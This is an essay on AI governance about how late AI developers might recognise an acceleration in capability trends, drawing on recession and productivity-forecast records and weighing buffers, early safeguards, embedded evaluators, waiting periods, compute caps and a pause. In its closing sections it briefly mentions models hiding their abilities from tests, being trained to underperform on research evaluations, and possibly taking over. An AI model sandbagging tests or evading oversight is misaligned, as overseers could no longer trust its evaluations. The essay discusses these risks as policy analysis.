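By April of the year before, economists' consensus forecasts had caught only 5 of 153 recession years, and the NBER has announced American recessions about seven months after they began. AI companies face a similar task with much less practice. The argument from recessions to AI runs as follows:

1. Experts with good data rarely predict a turning point, and they often take months to recognise one.
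2. People who track AI progress have shorter and noisier records than economists have.
3. Nothing else about AI makes a bend much easier to see than a recession.
4. AI companies should therefore plan as if nobody will predict a bend or recognise it promptly.

The evidence for the first premise is stronger on prediction than on recognition, because the Sahm rule has detected American recessions an average of 2.3 months after they began.

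The second premise is hard to dispute. Claudia Sahm could check her rule against nine recessions, but AI capability trends have bent only once or twice. The AI record also keeps changing. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model in November (*Our latest work*). Most of the objections concern the third premise.

Companies should plan to recognize a bend in the trend late, because a company that counts on spotting it early and fails to may have a dangerous model and no safeguards for it. A company that plans for late recognition and then spots the bend early has only wasted some effort.

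### What late recognition costs

An alert threshold works even if no one has noticed the bend in the capability trend, because it depends only on the model's score, not on how fast the model reached it.

Recognizing a change of pace also matters for sizing the buffer and for starting work on safeguards before any alert. The 45-point buffer in the earlier example would have to grow to 90 points if the pace doubled, but the company will not widen it until it knows the pace has changed.

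In the earlier example, a company expects its model to reach the capability threshold in 18 months and plans to start six months of work on safeguards in month 12. If the pace of progress doubles immediately, the model will reach the threshold in month 9, so the company has to start by month 3 to finish in time.

The recession record gives two estimates of how long the company will take to notice. If the lag is the same number of months, the company will take about two months if it is as fast as the Sahm rule and seven if it is as fast as the NBER. But both work mainly from monthly figures, so the lag could instead be the same number of readings, 2.3 or 7.3. A company that tests every three months would need about 7 or 22 months to collect that many readings, and one that tests every six months would need about 14 or 44.

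The delay in recognizing a recession is better measured in months if it comes mainly from caution, because a committee that wants to be sure will wait however often new figures arrive. If the delay comes from measurement error, it is better to count the number of readings.

| Recession lag carried over | Tests every | Bend recognised in month | Safeguards late, with an alert threshold | Safeguards late, without one |
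|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule, in months | 3 or 6 months | 2 | On time | On time |
| NBER, in months | 3 or 6 months | 7 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Sahm rule, in readings | 3 months | 7 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Sahm rule, in readings | 6 months | 14 | 6 months | 9 months |
| NBER, in readings | 3 months | 22 | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| NBER, in readings | 6 months | 44 | 6 months | 9 months |

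With an alert threshold, the delay is at most 4.5 months if tests run every three months and 6 months if they run every six, which is the loss the warning-time formula gives for a doubled pace. Without one, a company that hasn't noticed the bend keeps to its plan and starts in month 12.

For a company with an alert threshold, the size of the speed-up therefore matters more than the recognition lag. Under the warning-time formula, a speed-up of 3 instead of 1.5 adds three months to the delay with three-month tests and four months with six-month tests, while lengthening the recognition lag from 7 months to 22 adds only half a month. For a company that relies on its forecast alone, the recognition lag is the main uncertainty, and the choice of whether to count it in months or in readings can change whether the safeguards are 4 months late or 9.

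Two other assumptions can matter more than both. If the company had expected the threshold in 36 months instead of 18, it would have until month 12 to start the safeguards, and a seven-month recognition lag would do no harm. If the safeguards took twelve months instead of six, they would be three months late even if the company recognised the bend on the first day.

AI's record is short, but its recognition lags fall in the same range. Epoch AI dates the first bend to April 2024. METR noted a possible speed-up 11 months later, in March 2025. Epoch AI reported the bend on its public index in an analysis that used data up to December 17, 2025, 20 months after the change. Models had set a new record on the index eleven times by then, according to the scores and dates Epoch lists. Epoch AI has also fitted the trend from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, with growth of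 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Measured from that date, the lags are 6 and 15 months. The second speed-up, which METR dates to October 2025, took about a year to establish. All of these lags are longer than the three months in the example.

### Whether AI is easier to read than an economy

AI companies have an advantage over economists because they decide when to train a model and see the results first. A company about to use far more computation than usual has reason to expect a jump in capabilities, and afterwards it can judge whether the cause is repeatable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that could not continue. Outsiders have to guess whether that happened, but the developer would know how much computation it had used.

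But Anthropic could not tell from seeing the results first whether the steeper trend after Mythos Preview would last. Some inside information that could serve as an early sign is also little better than guesswork. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports that in Anthropic's surveys, staff estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) notes that the fourfold figure came from an opt-in Slack poll with fixed options and 130 responses. METR (2026) had criticised a different Anthropic survey, partly because METR's own research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, estimated the true coding speed-up at about 2 times.

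A company can still begin its safeguards before an unusually large training run, even if it cannot predict the trend afterwards. Knowing about the run in advance could shorten recognition lag by weeks or months, but only inside the company.

Recessions also differ from bends because they are falls that later reverse. Two recent American recessions were over before the NBER announced them. A lasting bend keeps producing evidence, so somebody will eventually recognise it, but nobody knows at the start whether a bend will last. *METR Time Horizons* found that recent horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, but still included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

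A fall in output may also be a bigger change, relative to the usual variation, than a speed-up in AI progress. In Hamilton's model, average growth drops by 5.4 points in a recession, against a standard deviation of 3.2. The formula for detection delays gives about 1.4 units of information for each quarterly GDP figure, compared with 0.5 for each quarterly test in the invented example of a doubled pace. On those numbers, the recession is nearly three times as easy to detect.

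Unlike economies, AI models have planned releases, so a developer knows roughly when its next model is due and can have tests ready. But the schedule doesn't show how large the gain will be, and irregular releases can look like changes of pace. Since April 2024, the gap between records on Epoch's index has ranged from a week to nearly four months. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that the jump to Mythos Preview was equivalent to about 2.9 doublings of the 50 percent time horizon in two months, but warned that the numbers were extremely uncertain. METR later measured the model's 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, about one doubling above the previous best of 1.5 hours.

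Outsiders can track a whole economy more easily than a few AI companies, because governments publish unemployment figures every month and AI companies publish nothing comparable. Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research relied substantially on private evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's updated review. In November, METR calculated faster recent growth on Anthropic's index than the company's latest system card had shown, mainly because METR's figure included newer, unreleased models, according to the science-communication group Globaia. People relying on public data therefore saw an older, slower trend.

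### Forecasts of productivity booms

A lasting rise in productivity growth resembles a bend in a capability trend more closely than a recession does, because growth speeds up and stays faster for years. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has covered productivity growth since the early 1990s. It collects forecasts of average growth over ten years once a year, in the first quarter, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters (PROD10)* page.

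*Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, by the economist N. Kundan Kishor, compares these forecasts with actual productivity growth. The median forecast stayed at 1.5 percent a year from 1992 to 1998, but growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent. The forecast did not move until 2000, although the boom in information technology was well under way by 1995.

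Most of the error came from the data. The government first estimated 1996 productivity growth at 0.8 percent, then raised the figure to 2.7 percent over years of revisions. Some of the increase came from better data on hours worked, and some from counting software as investment. In February 1997 the published average for the previous ten years was 0.7 percent, so a forecast of 1.5 percent was optimistic by comparison. The US Congressional Budget Office more than doubled its own ten-year projection between 1997 and 2001, once it had the revised data.

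Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. By 2004 they had raised their forecast to 2.5 percent, just as the boom was ending, and growth over the next decade fell to 1.3 percent. Kose reports in *Technology and long-term growth forecasts* that forecasts of world growth made a decade earlier were also too high for almost every year from 2008 to 2018. In both cases forecasters seem to have expected recent growth to continue, which makes forecasts too low when growth speeds up and too high when it slows.

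The five years from 1995 to 2000 cover five annual surveys. An AI company would take 15 months to collect five readings if it tested every three months, and 30 months if it tested every six. This comparison probably overstates the difficulty for AI. Forecasters should revise a ten-year forecast slowly, since a few good years may not last, and productivity growth rose by only about one percentage point. A doubling in the pace of AI progress should be detectable sooner.

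A company that recognises a bend in AI progress may widen its buffers just as the boom ends and progress slows again. Its alerts would then come earlier than necessary, which is expensive but leaves more warning time.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Early forecasts of AI benchmark performance were mostly too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) underestimated progress. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

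A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Its 169 participants forecast three language benchmarks and the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7 percent chance to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters put the chance of an Olympiad gold by July 2025 at 2.3 percent. Across all 38 questions scored so far, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

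Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The table shows median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, as scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
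| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Most of these respondents already expected very fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The year also favored their forecasts, because progress was fast for most of 2025 but fairly steady. The survey therefore tested how well people extend a trend and didn't test whether they can predict when one will bend.

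The forecasters did worse on the question most closely related to a safety framework. The median forecast was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had not expected models to give novices meaningful help.

When the pace changed again, forecasts quickly fell behind. In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be under about 40 hours. By March her guess was more than 100 hours. Most of the evidence came from a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how a forecaster can build up a case for a bend. Two models beating expectations in late 2025 had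 little effect on its forecast, because some models are bound to be large jumps. The forecast changed after the next models also beat expectations.

A Forecasting Research Institute panel was slower to react. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked experts how long the best 80 percent time horizon would be at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so the experts were mostly missing progress that had already happened.

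The same experts didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months requires a doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to 8 hours between the end of 2026 and 2030 implies more than two years per doubling. Like economists who expect next year to be normal, they accepted the recent speed and then forecast a sharp slowdown.

Cotra's broader forecasts held up better. In January she gave AI an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance of doing each of five others. If those odds were right, AI should have done about five of the ten by December. By mid-August it had done roughly four, according to the scores in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), though two of those were judgement calls. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she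 had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of schedule. Video and practical organising were about on schedule, and no AI had come close to planning a wedding.

Forecasters who expected acceleration all along have tended to err the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group later estimated that progress had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. According to FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast, the scenario's forecasters spent 2025 pushing back their dates for AI that can replace human programmers. In April 2026, about two years after the 2024 bend, they made a major update toward earlier dates, partly because time horizons were doubling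 every four months.

Forecasts about biology have erred in both directions. In a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports. Other forecasters then predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of those with AI would finish the three main tasks. The actual figure was 5 percent, slightly below the 7 percent who finished without AI, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

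If a company had used the virology test as its alert and novices' laboratory success as its capability threshold, the two errors would have given it more warning time. The alert would have come years before forecasters expected it, and the trial gave no sign that the mid-2025 models had reached the threshold.

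## Ways to keep more warning

A company that wants more warning can test more often, widen its safety buffer, prepare its safeguards sooner or slow its progress. The table uses the earlier example, with tests every three months, a six-month response time and a nine-month buffer. When the pace of progress doubles, the safeguards are 4.5 months late in the worst case. Each row shows how large one of these changes would have to be, on its own, for the safeguards to be ready on time.

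| What changes | In the example | Needed to be on time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation interval | 3 months | Impossible; even with continuous testing, the safeguards are 1.5 months late |
| Safety buffer, at the old pace | 9 months | 18 months |
| Response time | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Speed-up factor | 2 | 1 |

Combining several smaller changes would also be enough, such as monthly tests, a twelve-month buffer and one month of work finished in advance.

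### Testing more often

Monthly tests would raise the worst-case warning in the example from 1.5 months to 3.5. But good tests take time, and Anthropic doubled its interval in 2024 because frequent testing was taking time away from thorough testing. The conflict is worst near a capability threshold, where short intervals matter most. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status.

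Quick automated tests between full assessments can preserve warning time. Suppose a company runs one every month and follows a high score with a full assessment that takes a month. The company then confirms an alert at most two months after the model passes the alert threshold, which leaves at least 2.5 months of warning at the doubled pace. With only full assessments, run every three months and taking a month each, the company could have as little as half a month.

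A quick test is more likely to miss a capability that should raise an alert, because nobody has spent weeks getting the model's best work out of it, and each miss delays the alert by another month. The company can compensate by making the quick test easy to trigger. A false alarm at this stage wastes some testers' time but doesn't restrict anyone's use of the model.

Developers can also keep more warning time by testing a model before staff start using it. If staff use it for research first, it can speed up work on its successor before anyone knows what it can do. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period to prevent this. A developer would save checkpoints, or copies of the model, throughout training and file a digital fingerprint of each with an auditor. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing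 for a set period, initially 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.

Training would continue during the wait. annawang considered stopping it but thought this would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The plan's main weakness is that some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task.

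A deadline gives testers a reason to hurry that a minimum period does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time, and if AI progress sped up, the same staff would have more models to test.

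### Widening the buffer

To have safeguards ready at a speed-up factor of k, a company needs a buffer of

k × (Δ + L),

measured at the old pace. In the example that is 18 months for a doubling and 27 for a tripling. The company has to choose k in advance, and METR's range for Anthropic's current speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3. A buffer sized for a doubling would leave three months of warning if the pace tripled, half of what the company needs.

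A buffer measured in effective compute has to grow even more, because it is a ratio. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have to square its original sixfold buffer, to 36-fold, for it to last as long. If the pace tripled, the buffer would have to be 216-fold. In 2024 Anthropic could not confidently establish even the sixfold buffer.

The downside of a wide buffer depends on what the company does after an alert. If progress stays at the old pace, an 18-month buffer triggers the alert nine months earlier than necessary. If the company restricts the model at that point, its users lose nine months of full access unnecessarily. A wide buffer will also trigger the alert for more models that are harmless.

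A company can avoid much of this drawback by using two alerts. The first would only start work on the safeguards, and restrictions would begin only after the second. Some of the early work would be wasted if the dangerous model needed different protections, but that is better than restricting a harmless model for most of a year.

### Preparing safeguards before an alert

Anthropic showed how early preparation can work in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections already in place, although it had not established that the model needed them.

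After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if testing had not shown a need for them. It had judged 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in improving them.

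Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, and it was still testing when it released the model. Without the early work on those safeguards, Anthropic would have had to delay the release or go ahead with weaker ones.

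Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also checked conversations afterwards and paid people to report reliable ways around the classifiers.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit makes copying them slow, which gives security staff time to notice.

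These measures had modest drawbacks. The classifiers use extra computation and sometimes block harmless questions, though vetted customers can get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. The precaution may have been unnecessary, since models from mid-2025 did not help novices in the later laboratory trial. Even so, the drawbacks were worth accepting to avoid learning from actual harm that the protections were needed.

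Anthropic had been working on its next level of safeguards since 2023, so the three months between the two releases don't measure how long it took to respond. It also narrowed the security standard a week before the second release. A company can only prepare safeguards it knows how to build. Stelling and colleagues want companies to specify safeguards in advance because dangerous capabilities may arrive unexpectedly, but they found that most companies promise only to develop safeguards.

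### Signals that come before test scores

When an AI company shifts more computing power to research, the shift should be visible before the better models it produces. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a breakdown of how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors check it. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent for research to make its models more capable, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research, such as safety work. If the share for making models more capable rose to 80 percent, outsiders could learn of it within weeks, while the resulting models might be months away.

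Companies might hide research under other labels or move it to another firm's computers. Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects they did not count as capabilities research. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

Spending data would show a speed-up caused by a shift of computation into research, but not one caused by a better algorithm or by AI that makes the same computation more productive. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the latter.

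Algorithmic progress does appear in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure it during pretraining, the long first stage of training, before they have a finished model to test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of the company's progress on this measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says the graph shows a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

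Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, misses improvements made after pretraining and indicates little about what a model can do. An unexpected drop in perplexity during training would still justify running the next full round of tests early, even if nobody could say which abilities had improved.

Staff productivity is a more direct measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development, which is what companies most want to know. But staff surveys are poor evidence of this. The changes METR recommended to Anthropic's surveys would make the answers more precise but would not correct for people who overestimate how much AI helps them.

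### Evaluators inside the company

Some of the delay in 2026 came after Anthropic had the evidence, since it acknowledged privately in August what the public did not learn until November. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees, could shorten that delay.

Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require them at every frontier AI company. He conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

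An embedded evaluator could see an unreleased model's test results as they came in and watch how staff used the model. In the earlier example of a doubled pace, a regulator who relied on Anthropic's Risk Reports could get the news a month after the model crossed the capability threshold. If tests ran every three months and an evaluator passed on the results the same day, the regulator would have at least three months of warning.

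Evaluators working inside a company can give early warning only if they are allowed to pass on what they find. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, METR already has employee-level access to some of Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could make public. Evaluators can give early warning and still protect trade secrets if they have a right to report confidentially to a government agency. They would also need to stay independent of the people they work with every day.

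### Limits on the pace of progress

The remaining option is to reduce the speed-up itself. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a speed limit on AI that improves AI and for pacing the frontier as a whole, along with risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

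The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable for 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of models that each build the next without humans understanding them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days with each model that advances the frontier.

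For pacing more generally, Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to the original if-then commitment, with the government enforcing it. It would still depend on tests to show that a model had reached a threshold.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

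A waiting period can reduce only the part of a speed-up that AI causes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, out of a total speed-up of about 2 times. Removing AI's whole contribution would cut the total speed-up to about 1.2 times and raise the example's worst-case warning from 1.5 months to more than 4.5 months. A 60-day wait would add much less warning, because staff would keep using the previous model.

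### Why a six-week delay may gain only days

The AI Futures Project estimated how long Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous capabilities, using a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. In this model, the six-week pretraining delay postponed them by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is a median because the model's assumptions are very uncertain, and different assumptions give different delays.

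The estimate is small because only the large training run stops. Staff continue experimenting with existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they discover. The company mainly loses the extra research it would have done with the new model during those six weeks.

A simplified calculation shows how this can come to a few days. Suppose the new model would have made research 6 percent faster. Working without it for 42 days costs

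42 × 0.06 / 1.06 ≈ 2.4 days

of progress. If the new model would have made research 25 percent faster, the loss would be 8.4 days. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but the result similarly depends on how much better the next model is at research than the current one. Lifland thinks the published estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Each model arrives a little later because its developers had help from weaker AI, and that delays the next model too. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

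| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

In its figures for the longer wait, the AI Futures Project generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even if the whole two-month delay fell inside the safety buffer in the example, the worst-case warning would rise only from 1.5 to 3.5 months.

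The two-to-three-day figure still understates what Anthropic gained. The company delayed the run mainly to improve its security and alignment, and it gets the full six weeks for that work before the next model's weights exist. In the warning-time formula, the delay barely changes k but gives the company more of the response time it needs for that model.

### Caps on research computation

A limit on computation would slow progress more directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which time horizons depend on computation and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computation. In that model, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which would cancel a doubled pace. But the model excludes the case many of these proposals are meant to prevent, in which AI improves algorithms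 quickly without more computation.

Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay very rapid AI-driven progress by a year (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The company could use the freed computation to serve more customers and do more safety research.

A cap would take effect immediately, whereas a waiting period matters more later, when AI does more of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two. Both measures need outside checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade a waiting period by using the new model on unmonitored computers. A 14-day wait that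 a company imposes on itself has the same weakness.

### The case against slowing down

The usual objection, which Anthropic raised when it loosened its promise to pause, is that competitors will not slow down. A law that covers every American company only partly addresses this objection, because competitors in China might still not slow down.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead in computing power matters more, since it has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more research, extra computing power should let a country run more AI researchers and experiments, so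 America could recover from a temporary slowdown. Parrack also considers ways this could fail, such as export controls on chips breaking down, or China pooling its computing power while American companies do not.

These arguments support a slowdown of months, or perhaps a year, if the government can end it when the lead gets too small. They are much weaker support for one that lasts many years without China's agreement.

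Slower progress also delays AI's benefits, and Amodei gives those benefits as one of his reasons for not stopping development. A slowdown would delay medicines that only a better model could help discover. It would have less effect on the benefits people could already get from existing models, and shifting computation from research to customers would increase those benefits.

Another objection is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire*, written when GPT-4 was the most advanced model, argues that a pause would interrupt the cycle of trying a safety method, seeing how it fails and correcting it. This is a good argument against stopping before the relevant dangers can be studied. It has less force now that companies can examine misbehaviour in their models but don't reliably know how to prevent it.

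Companies could also game the limits. Larsen and colleagues note that developers could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would understate its ability. Developers might also train models to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on those tasks and checking the company's research records. Using several measures makes cheating harder, but no fixed measure will stay reliable once companies have a strong reason to beat it.

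Ending a limit can itself create a bend. During a slowdown, companies may accumulate chips and research ideas that they can't fully use. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that this leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends or fails suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. In that case, a safety buffer sized for the slower period would be much too small. If the ending is planned, companies know when the bend is coming and can widen their buffers beforehand. Ending the limit gradually would be safer still.

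In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to halting AI development and later resuming from a worse position, but is more open to adjusting its speed. He thinks the greater problem is that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so governments may rush to adopt a badly designed version.

### The case for a pause

Other critics think these measures are too weak, because a buffer only works if the tests can be trusted. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025. Like Bengio and colleagues, they argue that tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. They add that a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities, and that this would be more likely after a sudden leap in capability, when testing matters most.

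Collman and colleagues also fault companies for guarding only against dangers they have thought of. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. A wider buffer doesn't help with a danger nobody is testing for. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including from unknown dangers, and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. None of the five frameworks provided for putting probabilities on the risk.

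Such estimates would be very rough, and a company that wanted to continue could choose a low number. Still, publishing a number would let outsiders see what the company was assuming, while stating that the risk is acceptable would not.

Paul Christiano, who developed much of the original if-then approach, now wants AI development to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, the project would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

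Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely and keep the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's attempt to set an example from the front also encourages others to race.

Much of this disagreement is about response time. If the missing safeguards take months to build, a company can get enough warning from wider buffers, early preparation and a modest slowdown. But the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. With a response time of five years and tests every three months, a company preparing for a doubled pace would need a buffer equal to ten and a half years of progress at the old pace. Counted back from today, that period begins in the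 middle of 2016, two years before OpenAI released its first GPT model.
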